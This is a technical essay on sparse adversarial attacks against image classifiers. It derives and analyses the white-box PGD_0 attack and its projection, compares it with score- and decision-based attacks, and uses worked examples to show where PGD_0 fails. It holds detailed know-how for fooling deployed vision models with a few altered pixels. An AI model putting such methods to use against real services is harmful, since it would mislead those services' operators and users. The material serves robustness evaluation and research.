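# White-Box PGD Attacks under an l0 Constraint as a Reference for Black-Box Sparse Attacks

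## Sparse attacks and what the attacker can see

A sparse adversarial attack makes an image classifier err by changing a small number of pixels. Each of those pixels can change a lot; a grey one may turn pure red. In one example from *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022), altering 78 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph of a traffic light makes the classifier label it a street sign. Some sparse attacks need the model's internal weights to compute gradients, which measure how much the model's error would grow or shrink with a slight change to each pixel. Others need only the model's answers. To judge an attack that uses only answers, researchers want to know how well an attacker with full access would do, and Vo and colleagues took a gradient attack called PGD_0 as that ideal case.

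### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if the distance between them is at most some small bound and the model misclassifies x′. This definition assumes that small changes don't alter the true class, and there is some evidence for this when change is measured by the number of pixels altered. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a perception study in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels changed, which is 57 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. At 14.29%, or 146 pixels, 90% did.

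A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds when the prediction is anything other than the correct class y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the prediction is a specific class t, which the attacker chose in advance. With ten classes, nine outcomes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one of those nine counts for a targeted attack, so a targeted attack must change at least as many pixels as the smallest successful untargeted attack.

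### Counting pixels and counting channels

The l0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. For a colour image with d pixels, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

l0(x, z) = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[zᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ],

where i runs over the d pixels, j runs over the red, green and blue channels, and the bracket equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. Because of the maximum, a pixel counts once whether one of its channels has changed or all three. The size of the change does not enter. Other common distances work differently, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out: the l2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance and can stay small when many pixels change a little, while an l-infinity bound limits how far each value may move and lets every pixel move.

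Some attacks limit the number of changed channel values instead of changed pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, call these values features and warn that the two budgets are "not directly comparable". A budget of 50 pixels allows up to 150 changed values, while a budget of 50 values is enough to change one channel in each of 50 pixels or all three channels in only 16. Changing k values affects at most k pixels, and changing k pixels affects at most 3k values, so a perfect attack's success rate at k pixels lies between its success rates at k and 3k values.

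An attack that can change k pixels may raise a classifier's error much more than one that can change k channel values. Croce and colleagues tested their own attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The attack raised the classifier's error to 81.0% when it could change 24 pixels, but only to 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values. A table that lists a pixel attack and a channel attack together at "k = 50" therefore covers two different problems.

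### Two questions about one image

A fixed-budget attack tries to fool the model by changing at most k pixels of an image. It usually does this by maximising the loss, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct answer, over all images within k pixels of the original. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest number of pixels that fools the model, so it minimises the pixel count under the constraint that the prediction is wrong.

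If attacks gave exact answers, testing each image at every pixel budget k would provide the same information as finding the minimum number of pixels an attacker must change to fool the model. Suppose these minimums are 2, 3, 7, 12 and 40 for five correctly classified images. The median minimum is 7, and at k = 10 an attacker can fool the model on three of the images, which leaves a robust accuracy of 40%. The five minimums determine the robust accuracy at every k, and each image's minimum is the smallest k at which the attack succeeds.

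In practice, attacks solve these problems only approximately, so it matters whether they fix the budget or minimize the norm. Croce and Hein note that PGD_0 requires k in advance, so measuring robust accuracy at ten budgets takes ten separate evaluations, while a minimum-norm attack covers all budgets in one. A fixed-budget success at k = 50 is also weak evidence about the minimum, because it shows only that 50 pixels are enough for that image, when 6 might have been.

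### Why the choice of pixels is hard

A sparse attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The colours vary continuously, but the set of positions, the support, is a discrete choice. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, and the number of ways to choose 5 of them is

1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × 1,021 × 1,020 / 120 = 9,291,185,992,704,

or about 9.3 trillion. A computer that tested a million images per second would need some 108 days to try one colouring of each support. If the attacker also tried the eight extreme colours for every pixel, with each channel fully on or fully off, the same search would take more than 9,000 years, for a single image. On a 224 by 224 image with k = 50 there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ supports.

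A search over many combinations can still be easy. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with binary inputs, in which each input adds a fixed amount to the score whatever the other inputs are. An attacker who knows the weights can find the exact optimum by sorting the inputs by how much damage each one does and flipping the top k. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on which others have changed. Two pixels may do almost nothing separately but change the prediction together, so ranking single pixels is no longer enough to find the best set. Vo and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the minimum-pixel problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with image size. Practical attacks examine a tiny part of the space and return the best perturbation they find.

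### What one query returns

How good that search can be depends partly on what the attacker learns at each step. The literature distinguishes three levels of access.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. The attacks described here rely on the weights and architecture, which let the attacker compute gradients. One forward and backward pass on a CIFAR-10 image yields the ten class scores and 3,072 derivatives, one for each channel value.

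A score-based attacker submits an image and gets back the model's scores, ten in this case, or sometimes only the highest score and its label. If the model returns "cat, 0.62" and then "cat, 0.58" after the attacker changes one pixel, the attacker knows that the change helped. But estimating the whole gradient by changing one value at a time would take 3,072 queries beyond the first for a 32 by 32 colour image, and more than 150,000 for a 224 by 224 one.

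A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. In the same example, both queries return "cat", so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing. Decision-based attacks therefore often start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it back towards the original, checking at each step that it is still misclassified. Vo and colleagues point out that a model's owner can limit a score-based attacker to the same information by returning only labels.

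Both kinds of black-box attacker work under a query budget. Queries to a commercial service cost money, and a long run of nearly identical images may alert the operator.

### One step of ordinary PGD

PGD_0 adapts projected gradient descent, or PGD, to a pixel budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the ordinary version under an l-infinity bound. Each step moves the image in a direction that raises the loss and then projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest image that satisfies the constraints:

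xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The table follows three channel values of an image partway through an attack, with values from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 and a step size of 2.

| Original value | Allowed range | Current value | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
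|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 60 | 52 to 68 | 57 | − | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 |

Projection returns the first value to 128 because it passed its bound, leaves the second unchanged because it is within its range, and returns the third to 0 because it left the range of valid pixel values. Each value is constrained independently, so clipping each one to its nearest permitted level gives the nearest permitted image. A pixel budget removes this independence, because whether one pixel may change depends on how many others already have. The sign step is also far from sparse. It moves every value whose gradient is not zero, so a single step from the original image typically alters nearly all the pixels.

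Mądry and colleagues tested PGD under the l-infinity bound by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered closely, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, though they conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Their experiments did not include a pixel budget, so the conjecture has no comparable support under that constraint.

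### The case for a white-box reference

An attacker who has the weights can also carry out any black-box attack, whether score-based or decision-based, by running the model privately and looking only at the scores or the label, with no query limit and no operator watching. White-box attacks should therefore do better than black-box ones, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) states. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defences, arguing that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but that the reverse does not hold.

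Let m(x) be the smallest number of pixels that must be changed to fool the model on image x. Given unlimited computation, the best possible white-box attack succeeds by changing only m(x) pixels, and no black-box attack can succeed by changing fewer. Likewise, at a fixed budget of k pixels, no black-box attack can have a higher success rate than the best possible white-box attack.

But the bound applies to the best possible attack, and a gradient attack is not necessarily the best possible one. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on some image by changing 12 pixels and a decision-based attack does it with 9. Both results are upper limits on m(x), so m(x) is at most 9, and the gradient attack has missed a better solution. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the general point in terms of adversarial risk,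 the average loss when every input is the worst one within the budget. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on that risk. They call the shortfall the model's obscurity to the attack, which can't be computed directly without knowing the true risk.

A researcher can restore the ordering by running both attacks and keeping the better result for each image, since a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack. The combined result is then at least as good as the black-box one, but it may still not be close to m(x).

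Black-box attacks sometimes match gradient attacks, and not only under sparse budgets. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its score-based random search for l2 and l-infinity budgets was competitive with white-box PGD, even when PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack outperforming a white-box one as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are uninformative but adversarial examples still exist. This diagnosis requires a gradient attack that works well when the gradients are informative. They recommend specific attacks to start from for l1, l2 and l-infinity distortion, but none for l0.

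## How PGD_0 keeps a perturbation within k pixels

Croce and Hein proposed PGD_0, a gradient attack for the l0 distance, in 2019. It alternates between a gradient step and a projection, as ordinary PGD does, but both steps are different. The gradient step doesn't use the sign function, so some pixels change much more than others. The projection then returns all but at most k pixels to their original colours.

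### The loss and the gradient step

PGD_0 perturbs the image to maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Raising this loss makes the correct class less likely without favouring any particular wrong class, so the attack is untargeted.

A higher loss usually means the model is closer to a mistake, but not always. If the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and another class has 0.50, the model is wrong at a loss of 0.80. If the correct class has 0.30 and no other class has more than 0.25, the model is still right at a loss of 1.20.

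With xᵗ as the image after t iterations, one iteration of PGD_0 is

z = xᵗ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

xᵗ⁺¹ = P_k(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current image, η is the step size and P_k is the projection. The l1 norm ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it makes the sizes of the channel values' movements add up to η. Without the division, a step would hardly move the image when the model is very confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can then be tiny. The division keeps the gradient's proportions, so a channel value with ten times the gradient of another moves ten times as far.

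In a grey-scale example with four pixels, the image is x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the gradient is (0.028, −0.008, 0.010, 0.004), and η is 2.5. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, 0.050, gives (0.56, −0.16, 0.20, 0.08). Multiplying by η gives a step of (1.4, −0.4, 0.5, 0.2), which takes the image to y = (1.6, 0.1, 1.4, 0.6). Two values now exceed 1 and all four pixels have changed, so the projection has to bring the values back into the range 0 to 1 and limit the changes to k pixels.

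PGD_0 spreads each step over all the channel values in an image, so people use step sizes much larger than the pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1. When Croce and Hein used the attack in adversarial training, where a model learns from attacked images, they set η to 30000/255, or about 118. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 channel values, so each moves by 0.038 on average, or about 10 of the 255 brightness levels. Because gradients are uneven, a few values may move far outside the permitted range while most hardly move. The paper gives no step size for its attack tests, although the choice can affect which pixels the attack ends up changing.

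### Deriving the projection

After the gradient step, the attack needs the nearest image to y that satisfies two conditions. Every channel value must lie within its allowed range, from a lower limit lᵢⱼ to an upper limit uᵢⱼ, and at most k pixels may differ from the original image x. "Nearest" refers to ordinary Euclidean distance, so the projection minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)²

over all images z that meet both conditions, where i runs over the pixels and j over the colour channels.

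Without the pixel budget, we could solve this by clipping each channel value to its range, as in ordinary PGD. We write the clipped value as z*ᵢⱼ.

With the budget, each pixel has two options. It can return to its original colour, which adds Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² to the total, or it can change, in which case the clipped colour is the best available and adds Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − z*ᵢⱼ)². The difference between these costs is the gain from letting pixel i change:

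φᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − z*ᵢⱼ)².

If every pixel is reset to its original colour and the pixels in a set S are then allowed to change, the squared distance to y equals the squared distance with every pixel reset minus the sum of the gains φᵢ over S. The first term does not depend on S, so the best S with at most k members contains the k pixels with the largest gains. No gain is negative, because the original colour is within the allowed range and the clipped colour is at least as close to y. If fewer than k pixels have a positive gain, the projection changes fewer than k.

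The table shows the calculation for the four-pixel image with k = 2.

| Pixel | Original | After the step | Clipped | Cost of resetting | Cost of changing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Pixels 1 and 2 have the largest gains, so the projection keeps their clipped values and resets the others. This gives (1.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4), which has a squared distance of 0.65 from y. Pixel 3 moved 0.5 and pixel 2 moved 0.4, but pixel 3 was already nearly white, so clipping leaves only 0.1 of its movement. Keeping pixels 1 and 3, the two that moved furthest, would have given a squared distance of 0.72.

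For a grey-scale pixel, let a be the distance it has moved from its original value and r the largest move allowed in that direction. The gain is a² if a is no larger than r, and a² − (a − r)² = r(2a − r) otherwise. Pixel 1 in the table has a = 1.4 and r = 0.8, so its gain is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.60.

By this formula, the pixels PGD_0 selects when it starts from the clean image depend on the step size. If the step is so small that no pixel reaches its limit, the gains are proportional to the squared gradients, and the attack changes the k pixels with the steepest gradients. If the step is so large that every pixel goes far past its limit, the gain is close to 2ar. Since a is proportional to the gradient, the attack then ranks pixels by gradient times room. That product is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the pixel moved to its limit, so it is a more sensible criterion than the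 gradient alone when each pixel can change completely.

The same example shows why the sign step of ordinary PGD would work badly here. A sign step of the same total length moves all four pixels by 0.625. The gains are then about 0.391, 0.375, 0.115 and 0.390, so the projection keeps pixels 1 and 4, even though pixel 4 has the smallest gradient, half that of pixel 2. Because a sign step discards the sizes of the gradients, which pixels the projection keeps depends mostly on how much room each pixel has to move.

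The projection is exact and needs only one calculation per pixel and a sort, rather than a search through every possible support. It finds the permitted image closest to y, but another permitted image further from y may have a much higher loss, so the attack itself is not exact.

### Later iterations and restarts

The set of changed pixels can differ from one iteration to the next. If the new gradient at (1.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4), after division by its l1 norm, is (0.36, 0.20, −0.32, 0.12), a step with η still 2.5 takes the image to (1.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7). The projection measures movement from the original image, not from the last iterate, so the gains are 2.08, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.09. Pixels 1 and 3 now stay changed, and the result is (1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Pixel 2 has returned to its original value because the gradient step moved it back toward that value. Pixel 3, which the first iteration reset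 to 0.9, is now almost black.

Between steps, PGD_0 keeps the changes to pixels in the support and resets all other pixels to their original values. An unchanged pixel can therefore enter the support only if a single step changes it enough to displace a pixel whose change may have built up over several steps.

PGD_0 runs for a fixed number of iterations. Every projected image is within the budget, so any that fools the model is a valid adversarial example, even if it comes from halfway through the run. But nothing in the attack favors using fewer than k pixels. A gradient step changes nearly every pixel, so there are normally at least k positive gains and the projection uses the whole budget. The exceptions are pixels that are already at a limit and that the gradient pushes past it. For example, a black pixel that the step would make darker has a gain of zero.

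Croce and Hein report using 10 random restarts but do not describe the starting points. Their formula begins at the clean image and has no random step, so ten runs from there would all give the same result. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two usual starting points for ordinary PGD, the clean image and the clean image plus random noise.

For each restart, a third-party adaptation of PGD_0 on Hugging Face draws a random change for every channel value, uniformly over the allowed range, and projects the result to k pixels before taking the first gradient step. The 2019 experiments may have done this differently.

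If this kind of restart uses Croce and Hein's projection, the starting support will contain more very dark and very bright pixels than a uniformly random choice of positions would, because the projection keeps the largest movements. A black or white pixel can move by as much as 1, while a mid-grey pixel can move by at most 0.5. When the new value is uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared movement is 1/3 for a black or white pixel and 1/12 for a mid-grey one.

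Restarts help because an attack succeeds on an image if any one run fools the model. They help more when the runs differ more. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* cites earlier work reporting that random starting points for ordinary PGD can produce nearly identical model outputs, in which case many restarts may lead to similar results.

### Limiting how much each pixel changes

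With no limit except the valid range from 0 to 1, a sparse attack often leaves a few pixels in glaring colours. The projection can take an extra limit without any new derivation, because the clipping step works for any lower and upper limits. To stop each channel value from moving by more than ε, one sets

lᵢⱼ = max(0, xᵢⱼ − ε) and uᵢⱼ = min(1, xᵢⱼ + ε).

Croce and Hein call this the l0 + l-infinity attack. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the clipped values after the first step become 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. The gains fall to 0.27, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.03, and the projection keeps pixels 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Each pixel can now change by at most 0.1, so pixel 3 ranks above pixel 2 because the step moved it further. The bound therefore affects which pixels the attack chooses as well as how much it changes them.

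A uniform bound still has a weakness. A change of 0.1 may be invisible in grass but obvious in a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore designed a limit that depends on the image, which they call the σ-map. For each channel of a pixel, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and do the same vertically. The value σᵢⱼ is the square root of the smaller of the two. In a colour image, a changed pixel must then have the form

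zᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ,

where κ is a constant that the attacker chooses. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.09, then σᵢⱼ is 0.3, and with κ = 0.4 a channel value of 0.5 can range from 0.44 to 0.56. A pixel whose colour is constant in either direction cannot change at all. This protects flat areas, and also horizontal and vertical edges, where an altered pixel is easy to spot. All three channels share one λᵢ, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

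In this version, σ-PGD, a pixel's three channels can no longer move separately, so the projection finds the value of λᵢ that brings the pixel closest to y and clips λᵢ to its allowed range. It then calculates the gains and keeps the k pixels with the largest gains, as before.

Croce and Hein tested σ-PGD on 500 images per dataset. It reduced the robust accuracy of a normally trained MNIST classifier to 49.2% with 50 pixels and κ = 0.8, and that of a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 27.6% with 100 pixels and κ = 0.4. On the same models, PGD_0 without the σ-map reduced robust accuracy to 3.6% on MNIST with 15 pixels and 7.0% on CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels. The changes σ-PGD makes are less visible, but it fooled the models less often even with many more pixels.

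σ-PGD succeeded more often than a σ-map version of CornerSearch, the score-based attack from the same paper, which left robust accuracies of 80.4% and 52.4%. At the same κ its changes were easier to see. Croce and Hein suggest two reasons: σ-PGD always changes all k pixels, and it may make one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker in order to raise the loss. Lowering κ made the changes less visible but also reduced the success rate.

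### The 2019 measurements

Croce and Hein's main test of PGD_0 used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The classifiers were normally trained and used the Network in Network architecture, with accuracies before any attack of 99.66% for MNIST and 90.62% for CIFAR-10. PGD_0 ran for 20 iterations with 10 restarts at each of ten pixel budgets, which were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 for MNIST and 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 for CIFAR-10. Each image therefore took 200 gradient steps per budget, or 2,000 across all ten.

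They compared the resulting robust accuracies with those of other attacks, including CornerSearch and SparseFool. SparseFool is a white-box attack that minimises the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because this avoids the discrete choice of pixels and still tends to give sparse results. On MNIST, PGD_0 was the strongest attack at every tested budget of 4 pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it beat SparseFool but was slightly weaker than CornerSearch.

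The attacks ranked in the same order in a second test, which used 500 images per dataset and different networks. These are the robust accuracies for the normally trained models, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The Pointwise Attack is an earlier black-box method.

| Attack | MNIST, k = 15 | CIFAR-10, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD_0 | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| CornerSearch | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Pointwise Attack | 25.6% | 15.2% |
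| SparseFool | 41.2% | 57.0% |

On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch left 11 of the 500 images correctly classified and PGD_0 left 35. PGD_0 therefore failed to find an existing 10-pixel attack on at least 24 images, even though it used gradients and CornerSearch used only the scores. On MNIST, PGD_0 did better, leaving 18 images correctly classified while CornerSearch left 46. Neither attack gives the true robust accuracy of both models. A weak white-box attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Judged by SparseFool alone, the CIFAR-10 model would seem to withstand 10-pixel attacks on more than half of the images.

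PGD_0's clearest advantage was speed. Croce and Hein report these average times, in seconds per image, for the Network in Network experiments and for a larger test on Restricted ImageNet. They timed SparseFool using their own reimplementation.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_0, one budget | 0.06 | 0.19 | 13 |
| SparseFool | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17 |
| CornerSearch | 9.8 | 3.6 | 953 |
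| Pointwise Attack | 21 | 22 | not run |

At a single budget, PGD_0 was about 160 times as fast as CornerSearch on MNIST, 19 times on CIFAR-10 and 73 times on Restricted ImageNet. It compares less favourably when computing a curve across budgets, because it needs a separate run for each one. Running ten budgets takes 0.6 seconds per image on MNIST and 1.9 seconds on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 time is nearly twice as long as SparseFool's and about half as long as CornerSearch's.

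Restricted ImageNet groups some of the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine broad classes. Its images have 50,176 pixels, about 49 times as many as those in CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein took 100 validation images, 89 of which a normally trained ResNet-50 network classified correctly, and let each attack change up to 100 pixels per image. PGD_0 succeeded on 35 of the 89 images (39.3%), SparseFool on 44 (49.4%) and CornerSearch on 57 (64.0%).

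With so few images, the difference of nine between PGD_0 and SparseFool could be partly chance. The difference of 22 between PGD_0 and CornerSearch is harder to attribute to chance, and it means that at least 22 images had a successful 100-pixel perturbation that PGD_0 missed. The budget was also a smaller share of the image than most budgets in the small-image tests. A hundred pixels is 0.2% of a Restricted ImageNet image, equivalent to 2 pixels in CIFAR-10, where the tests went up to 20. So the good results on small images do not show how PGD_0 performs on large ones at a comparable sparsity.

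Croce and Hein called PGD_0 the best "cheap" attack and a valuable alternative to the slower CornerSearch. Its speed made it practical for adversarial training, which has to attack images repeatedly while the model learns. They recommended both PGD_0 and CornerSearch for evaluating robustness, and did not present PGD_0 as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve.

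## Why full gradient access does not guarantee the fewest pixels

A gradient measures how the loss responds to very small changes in the pixels, while a sparse attack makes large changes to a few of them. On a linear model this makes no difference, because a change ten times as large has ten times the effect. On a neural network, large changes can affect the loss very differently from small ones, so PGD_0 is not guaranteed to find the best pixels, or even to raise the loss from one iteration to the next.

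### When one gradient is enough

In the linear classifier with binary inputs that Croce and colleagues analyse, flipping input i changes the score for the correct label by

ŵᵢ = y wᵢ (1 − 2xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the input's weight and y is the correct label, written as 1 or −1. The last factor is 1 if the flip goes from 0 to 1 and −1 if it goes the other way. The gradient contains all the weights, so one gradient is enough to find the k inputs with the most negative values, which are the best ones to flip.

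An attacker who sees only scores could measure the inputs one at a time, which takes about 150,528 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random search starts with k inputs chosen at random, swaps one of them for an input outside the set, and keeps the swap if the score moves in the attacker's favour. To find how much faster this is, Croce and colleagues calculate how long it takes until all k inputs are among the best m, where m is larger than k.

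Suppose i of the k inputs already belong to the best m. A swap adds another if it removes one of the k − i others and brings in one of the m − i good inputs still outside the set. With d inputs in total, the probability of this is

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k).

The count never falls, because the search rejects any swap that replaces a good input with a worse one from outside the best m. Adding up the average waiting times gives the expected number of queries:

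E[t] = (d − k)k Σᵢ 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k)k (ln k + 2)/(m − k),

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, the bound on the right is just under 9,000 queries and the exact sum is about 6,800. The first good input takes about 30 queries on average. The last takes about 1,500, because the search has to pick the one remaining bad input for removal.

So random search needs less than a twentieth of the queries that measuring every input would take, but it only finds 50 inputs from the best 5,000, which are the top 3.3%. If a handful of inputs matter far more than the rest, changing these 50 may do much less damage than changing the best 50. Finding exactly the best 50 by random swaps would take about 12 million queries on average, about 80 times as many as measuring every input. On a linear model, then, an attacker with the gradient has a large advantage.

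Croce and colleagues point out that most modern networks are piecewise linear, so their result holds approximately in a small enough neighbourhood of the image. But a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white, and a change that large can easily move the image out of the neighbourhood.

### Step size and the choice of pixels

Even on a linear model, PGD_0 finds the best pixels only if its steps are large enough. Croce and Hein do not analyse this, but it follows from their projection, which ranks pixels by gain. If a step moves a pixel by a but the pixel only has room to move by r, its gain is 2ar − r². When steps are very large, the first term dominates, so pixels are ranked by gradient times room. On a linear model, that product is exactly how much each pixel can raise the loss.

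Suppose the attack may change only one pixel. The loss rises by 3 per unit of change in pixel 1 and by 1 per unit of change in pixel 2, but pixel 1 can change by at most 0.1 and pixel 2 by at most 0.9. The table compares two step sizes, where the step size is the number by which the attack multiplies the gradient.

| Multiplier | Movement of pixels 1 and 2 | Gain of pixel 1 | Gain of pixel 2 | Pixel kept | Rise in loss |
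|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 6 and 2 | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2 | 0.9 |

PGD_0 switches from pixel 1 to pixel 2 at a multiplier of about 0.58. Below that, more iterations do not help. With a multiplier of 0.2, pixel 1 starts the second iteration already changed by 0.1, and its gain rises to 0.13. Pixel 2 starts again from its original value, so its gain is still 0.04. PGD_0 therefore chooses pixel 1 again, in this and every later iteration. The rise in loss stays at a third of the best possible, even though the problem is linear, has only two pixels, and the gradient is exact.

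Researchers use widely different step sizes. In Croce and Hein's adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a step moved each channel value by about 0.038 on average. When Croce and colleagues used PGD_0 as an attack, they ran 2,000 iterations and set η so that the average was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Such different step sizes may lead PGD_0 to choose different pixels for the same image and model, so a PGD_0 result is hard to interpret without its step size.

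### How early choices persist

An unchanged pixel has to enter the support in a single step, so pixels that PGD_0 has already changed have an advantage, even if they contribute little to the loss. *RLGPA* (2026), a paper on a decision-based sparse attack, describes PGD_0 as "iterative magnitude pruning", which fits this behaviour.

On a linear model the size of the advantage has a simple formula. Let pixel 1 be at its limit after moving by r₁, let pixel 2 be unchanged with room r₂, and let c be the number that multiplies the gradient. Pixel 1's gain after the next step is r₁² + 2r₁a₁, and pixel 2's is 2r₂a₂ − r₂² if the step carries it to its limit. Write E₁ and E₂ for the rise in loss that each pixel produces when fully changed. Since a₁ and a₂ are c times the gradients, pixel 2 takes the place only if

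E₂ − E₁ > (r₁² + r₂²)/(2c).

When both pixels can move by 1, the new pixel has to be better than the one already selected by more than 1/c. A larger step reduces the selected pixel's advantage but never removes it.

On a neural network, the advantage can keep a pixel selected after it has stopped being useful. Suppose PGD_0 has turned a black pixel white over several iterations, and changing that pixel no longer affects the loss. The pixel's gain is still 1. Another black pixel can replace it only by moving more than 1 in a single step. If it moves by 0.3, the projection sets it back to zero, and the next step starts from there. Given the averages above, the required movement is more than 26 times the average in Croce and Hein's adversarial training, 20 times in the ImageNet attack and 2 times in the CIFAR-10 attack. Gradients are uneven enough that some values move this far, but many useful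 pixels may not.

A changed pixel can also drop out of the set of changed pixels when its gradient reverses. This does not remove a pixel that raises the loss only a little when changing a different one would have raised it a lot, because nothing causes the gradient at the changed pixel to reverse.

One possible remedy is to rank pixels by their estimated effect on the loss. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack as doing this by multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient, which is still a linear estimate. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, this attack changed a median of 11 pixels, compared with 2 for the score-based CornerSearch. The comparison does not isolate the ranking rule, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

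### How large steps can cycle

Very large steps avoid this problem, but PGD_0 then chooses its pixels almost entirely from the gradient at the current image, because the distance each pixel has already moved hardly affects the choice. If changing a pixel sharply changes that gradient, PGD_0 may never settle on a set of pixels.

Suppose an image has three grey-scale pixels, each of which can change by an amount u between 0 and 1, and the attack has a budget of one pixel. Changing pixel 1 raises the loss by 2.2u − 1.1u², pixel 2 by 2u − u² and pixel 3 by 1.5u. For pixels 1 and 2, the loss rises quickly at first and levels off as u approaches 1. Fully changed, they raise the loss by 1.1 and 1.0, while pixel 3 raises it by 1.5 and is the best choice. With η = 10, PGD_0 proceeds as follows.

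| Iteration | Changed pixel at the start | Gradient for pixels 1, 2 and 3 | Pixel kept | Rise in loss over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.2, 2.0, 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 2.0, 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2, 0, 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 2.0, 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The attack alternates between pixels 1 and 2 indefinitely, and every second iteration lowers the loss. With a small step such as η = 0.3, it selects pixel 1 and stays there. No step size leads it from the original image to pixel 3, because at least one of pixels 1 and 2 is always unchanged, and an unchanged pixel 1 or 2 has a steeper gradient than pixel 3 and can change by as much. A score-based attacker who turned each pixel fully on, one at a time, would find the best one in three queries.

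Random restarts help here only if the steps are not too large. Suppose a restart begins with pixel 3 half changed. With η = 0.3, PGD_0 keeps pixel 3 and raises the loss by 1.5. With η = 10, the first step replaces pixel 3 with pixel 1 and the cycle begins again. Small steps can therefore keep a run on a poor pixel, but they also let a lucky restart keep a good one. This is a reason to use smaller steps when restarts are meant to explore different supports, and larger steps when a single run needs to correct its early choices.

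These toy models show that both failures follow from PGD_0's update rule, but not how often they occur on real classifiers. An evaluator could find out by recording which pixels are in the support at every iteration and checking whether, in failed runs, the support stops changing early or keeps returning to the same few sets.

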